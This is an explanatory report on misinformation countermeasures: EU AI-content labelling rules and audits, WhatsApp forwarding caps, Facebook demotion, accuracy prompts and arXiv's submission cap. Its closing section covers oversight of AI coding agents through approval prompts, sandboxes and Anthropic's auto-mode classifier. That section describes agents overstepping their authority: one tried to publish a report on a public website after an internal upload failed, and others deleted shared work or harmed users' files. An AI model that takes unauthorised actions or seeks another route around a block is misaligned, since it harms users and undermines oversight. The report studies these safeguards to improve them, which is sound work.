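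The most serious omission in surveys is timing. Survey participants see the label when they first see the post, but on X in 2023, most people who reposted a false claim did so before it had a note. A survey could therefore measure a note's effect on each reader perfectly and still overstate its effect on the post's spread by a factor of about four.

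## How much AI-made content is labelled?

A program that makes an image can mark it before anyone posts it, so an origin label, unlike a Community Note, could be there from the first view. However, in August 2026, only about a third of the deepfakes about sensitive topics that researchers found on four large platforms had such a label.

### Who has to label what

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, must mark its images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read, and must give people a way to detect the mark. Deployers, who use such a system professionally, must put a visible or audible label on deepfakes, and must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with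 a lower cap for small firms.

The European Union gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-made content. That grace period has ended, as Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

The table applies the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) to six cases. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may read the law differently.

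| Case | Must the tool's provider mark it? | Must the user label it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's advert with a deepfake of a celebrity | Yes | Yes |
| A deepfake that a private person posts on social media | Yes | No |
| An AI summary on a newspaper's site, checked by a responsible editor | Yes | No |
| A film with a digitally de-aged actor | Yes | Yes, but unobtrusively |
| An AI-made advert in which mice argue about cheese | Yes | No |
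| A photograph with minor colour corrections | No | No |

The exemption for private users is probably the largest gap, because a private person's deepfake can reach as many people as a company's. The exemption ends once someone regularly earns money from the activity. The AI Act also does not cover platforms that only host other people's content, although the European Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce certain risks, including those to elections and public health. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so but does not require them, so platforms have no firm duty to label.

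California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI developers to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment will also require large platforms to show users the origin data they find. These requirements concern where a file came from rather than whether it is dangerous, so the information is closer to the neutral facts that American courts are more likely to let a state make companies disclose. China has required both visible labels and hidden marks since September 2025, and platforms there must check uploads for them. India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require labels on realistic synthetic media, and large platforms there must ask users to declare such media.

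### From the generator to the screen

A viewer sees an automatic label only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives editing and upload, and the platform detects it and displays a label. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested this process on 21 September 2026. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted all the files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the videos on YouTube, then checked for labels after 24 hours.

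Fifteen of the 17 files from these tools carried at least one mark that software could read. This was usually metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture, and it often followed C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of a file's origin. Some files also had an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which is a pattern in the image itself. The other two files, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

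All ten are well-known tools, though. The Commission's guidelines exempt open-source components that are not complete AI systems, so someone who runs an open-weight model at home may get files with no mark. Text is also harder to mark than images, because copying and pasting it removes any metadata. Still, Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark text from its model Claude, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

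Metadata is easy to lose because screenshots don't preserve it and platforms often strip it. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the file. Someone who saves a labelled video from one platform and reposts it on another may therefore post an unmarked file. This is a reason to use more than one kind of mark. Under a March 2026 draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice, providers would use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

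The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. TikTok and YouTube both say they read C2PA metadata, but TikTok missed both files from OpenAI, and YouTube missed the videos from OpenAI and Grok, even though all of these carried that metadata. X labelled nothing from Meta, Adobe or CapCut. Still, detection seems to have improved. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier test by Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator, in which YouTube labelled about half of the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. The two tests used different sets of tools, which may explain part of the rise.

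Even a label that a platform has applied may stay out of sight. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in a post's description, which takes a click or two to open. In a larger sample of posts, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. Multiplying these shares by the results of the upload test gives a rough idea of how often a viewer would see a label on a freshly made file:

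| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Labels directly visible | Rough share with a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 60% | 49% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 100% | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 100% | 41% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 82% | 51% |

Instagram detected the most files but ranks below TikTok in these estimates. There were too few uploads for a firm ranking, and the estimates all apply to users who did not try to remove the marks.

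### Labels on real posts

The larger sample came from an audit of what people post. At the end of August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for 20 keywords and collected 10,722 public posts with an image or video. Fifteen keywords concerned subjects on which EU law requires platforms to reduce risks, such as "war", "trump" and "migrants", and five concerned AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". Three of the researchers then judged which of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, were deepfakes under the Commission's definition.

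The researchers found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from the risk keywords. Of those 43, 14 (33%) had a label, applied by either the platform or the creator. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. When the researchers also counted AI-made posts that weren't deepfakes, the labelled share on these subjects ranged from 20% to 50% across the platforms, but there were too few posts to tell which platform labels the largest share.

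Across both groups, 58% of the AI-made content carried a platform label or a visible disclosure in the picture, such as a watermark. Labels were much more common on posts found through the AI keywords, as one would expect if creators who tag a video "madewithai" mostly don't want to fool anyone. The overall rate therefore overstates how well labels cover the posts that matter most.

The audit counted posts rather than views. The median deepfake had 160,000 views and the average was 8 million, so a few posts must account for most of the audience. The share of views that went to labelled posts could be far above or far below a third, depending on whether those few had labels.

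The researchers classed a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had judged unclear or apparently genuine carried a platform's AI label. The sample also could not include deepfakes that the platforms had already removed. A missing label does not show that anyone broke the law, since the creator may be a private user or may have made the deepfake before August.

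Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two older audits, by the research group AI Forensics, that found less labelling by platforms themselves. In June 2025, about half of the AI content in top search results on TikTok had a label, compared with less than a quarter on Instagram. Creators had applied most of these labels. Two months later, TikTok itself had labelled only 1% of the posts from accounts that used AI agents to produce content. By August 2026, creators had applied only about 40% of the labels on the two platforms.

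### When content is "AI-generated enough"

Anyone labelling AI content first has to decide what counts. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, points out that a video may use AI to add subtitles, correct a voice, edit the background or invent people entirely. Almost all content will soon involve some AI, so Sekwenz thinks it is better to ask whether AI materially changed what the content communicates.

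The Commission's guidelines similarly count fixing grammar or translating a text as minor editing, but not summarising it. Adjusting a photograph's colours usually requires no mark, but changing a person's skin colour does. Removing a passer-by from the background does not necessarily make a picture a deepfake, but substantially changing the background of a news photograph might.

The definition of a deepfake is also broader than the everyday meaning. The person or event shown doesn't have to be real, as long as it could plausibly exist. Content may qualify even if only children or older people in its likely audience would take it for genuine. These rules depend on context, so a program that sees only the file can't fully apply them.

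People also find it hard to judge what counts as a deepfake. Rijsbosch and colleagues turned the guidelines into a detailed codebook and practised on other posts first, yet pairs of coders agreed on only 84% of their deepfake judgements before discussing them. The team also found obviously stylised pictures of politicians that didn't meet the definition of a deepfake but could still do harm.

A low threshold for labelling puts labels on so much harmless content that viewers learn little from them, while a high one leaves more AI content unlabelled, and viewers may take it as authentic. One remedy is a more detailed label. Sekwenz describes proposed EU icons that distinguish "AI generated" from "AI modified" content. Around 190 organisations had signed the EU code of practice by the end of July 2026, according to CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.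 But the icons are optional, and Rudl (2026), in *Trügerische Transparenz*, quotes the researcher Raphael Fischer's warning that users shouldn't have to learn a new labelling system for every platform.

Mistakes matter more when a platform does something other than label content. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a statement whenever they restrict content. Sekwenz counted 153 million statements about content tagged as synthetic media from September 2023 to April 2026, nearly all from Facebook and Instagram.

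| Measure reported | Statements |
|---|---|
| Removal | 129.8 million |
| Demotion | 19.1 million |
| Label | 1.4 million |

By these figures, platforms use friction on synthetic media about a hundred times as often as disclosure. The true ratio is probably much lower, because platforms may apply many labels without filing a statement and may have removed some of this content for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, the figures suggest that if a platform wrongly classes a creator's work as synthetic, the creator could lose their audience rather than only have the work labelled.

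### Why creators stay quiet

Someone who wants to deceive has good reason to leave a fake unlabelled and strip its marks. Only one of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through the risk keywords had an AI keyword in its caption.

Honest creators also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, one by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and one by Carney, Riveros and Tully, which found that engagement can fall when content carries an AI label. The loss probably varies a lot, since plain AI labels barely changed people's willingness to share in the survey experiments described earlier. Even a modest loss matters to creators whose income depends on views, and these creators are among the professional users covered by the EU's labelling duty.

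Platforms can weaken both incentives by labelling content themselves. Suppose a label reduces a post's views by 30%. On a platform that never adds labels, a creator who doesn't disclose avoids that whole loss. If the platform would label 61% of such posts anyway, the rate in the upload test, not disclosing avoids an average loss of only 0.39 × 30%, or about 12% of views. Automatic labels therefore reduce the number of views creators give up by disclosing, and they also cover posts whose creators would never have labelled them.

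### YouTube's detector

In May 2026, YouTube introduced its own detection system, in addition to reading C2PA metadata and labelling the output of its own AI tools. It has not explained how the system works. In the upload test, YouTube labelled a Luma video that had no machine-readable mark, so the new system may have detected it from the picture. Labels were also much more common on YouTube videos uploaded from July 2026 onwards than on earlier ones. The new system may explain this increase, but so could a rise in AI videos or in labelling by creators.

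A detector that judges the picture will sometimes be wrong, and how much this matters depends on how common AI content is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI videos and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. If 11% of videos are AI-made, about 15% of its labels will be wrong:

0.89 × 0.02 / (0.89 × 0.02 + 0.11 × 0.9) ≈ 0.15

If only 1% of videos are AI-made, the same detector will be wrong for 69% of the videos it labels. A platform can avoid this by requiring stronger evidence before it labels a video, but then it misses more AI-made videos.

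YouTube lets creators remove labels applied by its detector, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This protects people whose genuine videos look artificial. But anyone who has stripped out the marks that identify a deepfake as AI-made can also remove the detector's label.

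## Do limits on sharing and posting reduce harm or only traffic?

AI labels get lost between the generator and the viewer, and some creators remove them. Caps on forwarding or posting don't depend on labels, because a platform can apply them without knowing whether a message is false or AI-made. Forwarding caps and demotion seem to reduce the traffic they target. Whether they reduce harm is much less clear, because the companies that use them publish few results and people can often send the same thing by another route. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary misinformation, but a forwarding cap works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

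### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp at first let users forward a message to 256 people or groups at once. It later cut the limit to 20 and then to five, introducing the limit of five in India in 2018 and then extending it worldwide. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it limited "highly forwarded" messages, which people had already forwarded more than five times, to one chat at a time.

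WhatsApp reported that the five-chat limit had reduced forwards by 25%, and that the one-chat limit had reduced highly forwarded messages by 70% within two weeks, according to TNW's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020). Both figures are the company's own and measure only how many messages were forwarded. Because WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, the company can't read them to check for misinformation, so nobody knows whether misinformation fell by the same proportion.

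The 70% figure may also overstate how much less the messages spread. No comparison group kept the old limit, and the pandemic was changing what people sent each other. Copying a text into a new message, or saving a picture and sending it again, would presumably have started a new count.

How much harmless traffic a limit stops depends on the chat. In Brazil, fact-checkers examined the 61 most popular images from public political groups and found that only 10% were true. A limit would mostly stop falsehoods in those groups, but jokes and photographs in a family chat.

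### How long a limit delays a message

Only a chat's members can read it, so researchers have used public groups and a model to estimate the effect of forwarding limits. For *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), Melo, Vieira and colleagues collected messages from 6,470 public political groups, with about 389,000 users in total, in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections. They tracked images, because copies of a picture are easier to match than reworded text, and treated two groups as connected if they shared a member.

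They then simulated a message spreading through this network like a disease. A user starts out "susceptible", becomes "exposed" when someone posts the message in one of their groups, and becomes "infected" when they pass it on. The researchers compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 on the number of groups to which each infected user could send the message. A limit of five restricts only people who belong to more than five groups, but those people connect distant parts of the network. Some of the Indian users belonged to more than 300 groups.

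The lower limits slowed the message by about ten times according to one passage of the paper, and by up to a hundred times according to another. Highly viral messages still reached the whole network. This is partly because users in the basic model never lose interest, so a limit can do little except delay the message.

Slowing a message down is useful if people stop sharing it before it reaches most of the network. About 80% of the images that appeared in at least two groups lasted no more than two days. If a rumour would otherwise reach most of a network in five hours, a tenfold delay would stretch that to 50 hours, and many rumours would be fading by then. A hundredfold delay would stretch it to about three weeks, and few rumours would last that long.

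Melo and colleagues also gave messages a limited lifetime and based the simulation's speed on real posting times. Even with a forwarding limit of five, a message reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes in one version of the simulation. In Brazil it took about two days to reach half the users, and in Indonesia more than two weeks to reach 80%. The same limit could therefore stop most rumours in one country and very few in another. The Indian groups contained more automated, spam-like posting. Limiting how often an account can post might slow this more than limiting forwarding would.

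A delay also gives someone time to step in. Melo and colleagues suggest that WhatsApp could switch off forwarding for a suspect message when many people have seen it but few have passed it on. The company would first have to recognise the message, which is difficult with encryption. In *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) propose a way to flag content that fact-checkers have already debunked without breaking the encryption. They found that people in public groups in Brazil and India kept sharing a good deal of false content after it had been debunked. The flag would warn people who had not yet seen the message while the forwarding limit slowed its spread.

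The model left out other routes, such as WhatsApp's broadcast function, which in 2019 still let users send a message to up to 256 contacts at once. Poynter (2019), a journalism institute, reports that after Brazil's education minister claimed that there were naked people all over university campuses, old and out-of-context pictures of nude students spread through WhatsApp. Their circulation rose by 950% within 24 hours, although the five-chat limit was already in force. The episode shows that a large surge was still possible under the limit. It doesn't show that the limit failed, because the pictures might have spread further without it.

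### Demotion on Facebook

Facebook ranks posts in each user's feed by a relevance score, and it demotes a post by lowering that score. Demotion needs someone to judge what is false, so it works better on public feeds than in encrypted chats.

Facebook can demote a single post or everything from one source. At the time of the 2020 US election, it reduced a page's visibility if fact-checkers had rated two of the page's posts false within 90 days. The threshold for groups was three posts. In May 2021, the company extended similar penalties to individual accounts (*Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*, 2021).

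Facebook estimated that a false rating cuts a post's reach by 80%, according to *Debunked Fake News Still Being Shared Despite Facebook’s Promises* (White, 2018). Outsiders could not check this because they had no access to view counts. *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites* (Vincent et al., 2022) used likes, shares and comments instead.

| Sources under the penalty | Median change in engagement |
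|---|---|
| Groups that had posted Facebook's notice of the penalty | −16% per post |
| 138 groups that had shared at least two false links within 90 days | −31% per post |
| 275 websites with at least two widely shared false articles | −41% per article |
| 168 other websites, with smaller audiences | −47% per article |

For the groups in the first row, the researchers compared the 30 days before the notice with the 30 days after. For the rest, they compared periods when the penalty should have applied with periods when it should not. They had to infer those periods from incomplete lists of fact-checks, which probably makes the estimates too low. But they had no unpenalised group to compare with, so engagement might have changed for reasons other than the penalty.

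The total engagement of the penalised groups showed no trend during 2021. Engagement with the websites fell on Facebook after mid-2020, but it followed the same curve on Twitter, which had no partnership with fact-checkers. Vincent and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the policy reduced engagement in the long run, because nobody knows what the totals would have been without it. A lasting effect would be surprising if the penalty is based only on the past 90 days and a group can cancel it by deleting the offending post.

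The penalty also affects true posts, because it applies to everything a group publishes. In the typical group that had posted the notice, only about 10% of links led to sites with low credibility ratings. Most of what Facebook demoted in these groups probably came from more reliable sites. The share of links to low-credibility sites was still 10% after the notice, so the penalty did not lead the groups to choose better sources.

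### Studies with access to Facebook's data

The best field evidence on views comes from a collaboration between outside academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) analysed about a billion posts that American adults had reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Around the election and after the storming of the Capitol, Facebook used emergency measures that it called "break the glass". One was a "virality circuit breaker", like the one in the simulated combinations described earlier.

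The spread and reach of misinformation dropped dramatically during the periods of heavy moderation. The reach of political content overall also fell, though by less, so the measures may have reduced the audience for some legitimate posts too. David Lazer, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that misinformation was unlikely to have fallen to almost nothing on its own just before an election. That seems right, but he added that Facebook had pressed "many buttons" and that "we can't really say which one of them mattered". The researchers asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not get them. The only specific figure for the effect of demotion alone on views is still the company's 80%.

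Most ordinary content reached its audience through pages with many followers, while misinformation spread more through long chains of individual users. The usual penalties for repeat offenders applied to pages and groups, not to the individual users who passed on most of the misinformation.

The other internal data appear in the supplement to the study of accuracy prompts by Lin, Garro and colleagues. Meta's researchers looked at people who often shared misinformation and plotted when they reshared posts that fact-checkers rated false. Resharing almost stopped after the rating. But a rating triggers a label, a warning to anyone about to reshare the post, and sometimes demotion, so the plot can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of friction. Some of the drop may also have happened without a rating, because interest in posts fades as they age.

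Fact-checking coverage was a problem here too. Shortly after the three-week study ended, fact-checkers had identified slightly less than half of the false posts that these people reshared during it. The rest circulated throughout the study with no label, warning or penalty. This count includes only posts that fact-checkers eventually identified as false.

Reducing views also may not reduce harm much. Another study from the collaboration found that reshares amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. If that holds for false posts, halving their views might not change the average voter's mind. But a rumour can kill people even if nearly everyone who sees it dismisses it. Dozens of people in Iran died after drinking methanol, apparently because of a rumour that alcohol prevents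 COVID-19.

### Accuracy prompts on Facebook and Twitter

Unlike demotion, accuracy prompts don't require anyone to identify false posts first. In their field trials, Lin, Garro and colleagues delivered the prompts as adverts, which users could scroll past. How long the effects lasted and whom they reached matter as much as their size.

| | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the trial | 33,043,471 | 75,763 |
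| Prompts | About three in three weeks | About three a day for 8 to 22 days |
| Main effect on recent sharers of misinformation | 2.6% fewer people shared any in the next hour | 3.7% fewer low-quality posts |
| Effect on other posts | Not significant | Not significant |
| Over time | Nothing detectable over three weeks | No sign of fading during the campaign |

Meta ran the Facebook trial in early 2023. Some users saw tips for critical thinking, some saw a nine-second video about emotional language, and some saw one of several messages, chosen at random. The control group saw ordinary adverts. Only 6.5% of users had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, and the prompts had no measurable effect on the other users.

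Among recent sharers, the proportion who shared misinformation in the hour after the first prompt fell from 2.19% to 2.13%, or about 600 fewer people among the roughly one million who got prompts. A platform could repeat the prompt often at little cost. Still, the effect is very small for one of the largest experiments on misinformation, and it was indistinguishable from noise by the end of three weeks.

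The Twitter trial suggests that repetition helps. The researchers used 50 different videos so that people wouldn't get used to any one of them. Only about 60% of targeted users saw an advert, and the estimated effect on them was 6.3%. A fourth experiment, with 81,290 people who had not shared such material recently, found no effect. Across all four experiments combined, the fall was less than 1%, which could be due to chance.

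The Twitter results are weaker evidence about falsehood than the Facebook ones. For the American users, the researchers counted a post as low-quality if it linked to a site with a poor reliability rating, whether or not the article was true. For the mostly Canadian users, they counted hashtags associated with an anti-vaccination protest. The number of other posts hardly changed, which suggests that the prompts mainly affected low-quality posts, but the low-quality share of users' posts did not fall significantly.

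### Flags and nudges in Kenya and Nigeria

An experiment in Kenya and Nigeria tested both warnings about specific posts and general prompts to think. Offer-Westort and colleagues recruited 15,292 people through Facebook adverts, and a chatbot on Messenger showed them real posts about COVID-19 cures and prevention. The first stage narrowed down the 40 combinations mentioned earlier, and the second stage compared the most promising measures with no measure. These measures included a fact-checker's warning flag on false posts and a nudge that asked people to judge whether an unrelated post was accurate.

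The flags had no significant effect on willingness to share false posts. The nudge reduced it by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 4.2), a 4.9% drop from the level without any measure. Under the definitions used here, the flags are disclosure and the nudge is a borderline case, because people had to answer a question, but only once.

This does not prove that the nudge works better than the flag. In an earlier version of the paper, *Battling the Coronavirus ‘Infodemic’ Among Social Media Users in Africa* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2023), the flag's estimated effect was a fall of 0.6 points, with a standard error of 1.2, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of nearly 2. That range includes the nudge's effect. The same version found that Facebook's ten tips for spotting false news reduced willingness to share false posts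 by 3.4 points, more than the nudge did. Tips are a form of disclosure, so the experiment favours advice about how to judge posts over a mark on a particular post, but it doesn't favour friction over disclosure in general.

Neither the nudge nor the tips significantly reduced willingness to share true posts, although the estimated effect of the tips was a fall of 1.5 points. People also did not seem to switch to private channels, as the nudge reduced willingness to share false posts by about two points both by private message and on public timelines. Without any intervention, 39.6% were willing to send a false post by private message and 36.7% to put it on their public timeline, whereas they preferred the timeline for true posts. These are all stated intentions from people who clicked on an advert and knew they were in a study.

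Given the weak result for flags alone, the extra warning before resharing and the demotion may account for much of the near-total stop in resharing on Facebook. Testing this would require an experiment that switched each part on and off, and Meta is one of the few organisations that could run it.

### arXiv's cap on papers

Posting limits were recently tested on AI-assisted work. The website arXiv publishes research papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators check each submission. It already required authors to disclose their use of AI, but moderators were still struggling with the volume. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at once.

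arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors send in many poor papers and take up far more than their share of moderators' time. The site also reported more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of researchers splitting one study into several articles.

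arXiv had already tried other kinds of friction. About a year earlier, it restricted review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop.

Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September, but October has an extra day, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. Submissions had grown by an average of 2.8% a month over the previous two years, so the cap might have slowed growth slightly, or October might have been an ordinary month.

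Even a clear rise in total submissions would not show that the cap had failed, because the cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers a month. For example, if 200 people who had each been sending in eight papers a month now send two, their total falls from 1,600 to 400. If everyone else's output grows by 5%, from 38,400 to 40,320, the overall total still rises, from 40,000 to 40,720. Moderators might still have less work if those 200 people had been causing most of the problems.

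Total volume doesn't directly measure quality, either. More submissions could mean more slop or more good research done faster with AI. Rejections are a better sign, and CERN Courier reports that arXiv's rejection rate has risen and the number of papers held back for review has risen faster. Those figures are imperfect too, since moderators may have become stricter. Rejected papers count towards the cap, which might improve quality by giving authors a reason to choose their best work.

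The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that large collaborations can easily get around the limit by having different members take turns, because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month between them. People can also send papers to other repositories, which would move the work to other volunteers. But a researcher could also stay within the limit by merging three thin papers into one good one, which would be welcome because nothing of value would be lost.

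The cap will delay some good papers. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of science to how much time moderators have, when a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Someone with three sound papers in a month must hold back the third or ask a co-author to submit it. But Dietterich says the flood of submissions was already delaying good papers by days or weeks, so the cap may shorten the wait for everyone else while it delays prolific authors. Comparing how long accepted papers waited before and after October would show which effect is larger.

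## Can a user's approval stop a dangerous action by an AI agent?

AI agents usually ask the user before taking a risky action, but the largest test so far suggests that asking gives little protection. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that paid testers had refused a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. But independent studies also find that people often approve actions without looking closely.

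### Three ways to control an agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used all three main designs. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), it could at first read files freely but needed the user's approval to change files or run most commands. These approval prompts count as disclosure here because they rely on the user's judgement.

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach. In Claude Code's version, the operating system lets the agent, and any program it starts, change files only in the current working folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. Both limits are necessary because an agent with open internet access could send out passwords it had found, and one that could change any file could remove the limit on its internet access. The user gets an approval prompt only when the agent tries to go outside these limits. In Anthropic's internal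 tests, sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84%, according to *claude code sandboxing*.

The third design is a classifier that checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Sandboxes and classifiers are both forms of friction, because they work even when the user isn't paying attention.

| Design | What stops a dangerous action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The user refuses | The user may approve out of habit |
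| Sandbox | The operating system prevents it | Harm inside the boundary still goes through |
| Classifier | Another model judges it too risky | The model sometimes judges wrongly |

A sandboxed agent can still delete a week's work if that work is in its folder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and sandboxes get in the way of the many tasks that need network access. Users who tired of approval prompts could turn the prompts off, but this left them with no protection. Anthropic built its auto mode classifier mainly for those users.

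### Auto mode step by step

Auto mode combines several checks:

1. When the agent reads a web page, a file or the output of another program, a detector scans the material for hidden instructions. If something looks suspicious, the detector adds a warning for the agent.
2. When the agent proposes an action that can't change anything, such as searching files, the action runs at once. So do actions the user has allowed in advance, but auto mode ignores permissions broad enough to let any code run.
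3. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later.
4. Every other action goes to the classifier, which is itself a language model. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
5. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning through it, and may let it go ahead.
6. If the model still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

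The last step deals with substitution, since an agent that fails to do something one way often tries another. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public website. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and prevents hidden instructions in a web page from reaching it. But the classifier's input doesn't always show where the agent got a detail. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, for example, the input may not show whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it.

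The classifier mainly decides whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. Someone who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the old versions of the code on their own machine. Deleting the shared copies would go beyond the request, so auto mode should block it.

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted. Because the test included only 52 dangerous cases, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

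In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic said auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action. The August study tested how many people check that carefully.

### The August 2026 study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research company recruited 1,053 professional testers to work in a purpose-built coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands actually ran. The classifier then judged the same commands.

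Anthropic published the totals and the number of cases in which only one of the two caught the command. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers seldom caught what the classifier missed, although the hope that they would is one argument for keeping a person involved. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the two had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but every action would have needed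 a prompt. If the study used only a few different commands, though, these six refusals may reflect one or two of those commands more than people and classifiers in general.

Refusals also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts, would produce this pattern. Some of the decline may instead come from testers who click quickly, since they get through more prompts and may have been careless from the start.

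Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Showing people fewer prompts would therefore probably help only a little. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and others may have thought nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. People whose own files are at risk might be more careful, so developers at work probably reject more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual.

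The test design may also have made the classifier look better than it is. A planted command has nothing to do with what the tester asked for, so nothing in the conversation looks like permission for it. The classifier is known to mistake vague requests for permission, and planted commands don't test for that. The 17% miss rate from March comes from fewer cases, but those cases are more like the mistakes agents really make.

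These objections would have to explain a very large gap. Even if developers working in their own code refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only about 41% of them, half the classifier's rate on the harder March cases.

### Prompts in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the March article. A high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

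A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Coverage in the earlier formula is therefore at most about 75%. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the remaining sessions, prompts would stop about 10% of all dangerous commands. This estimate is rough because people may turn prompts off mainly for low-risk work. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends skipping all checks only inside isolated environments, where an agent can do less damage.

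*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do to the files. For example, a prompt may ask for permission to run a setup script without showing what the script contains. The collection includes only failures, so it can't show how many accidents the prompts prevented.

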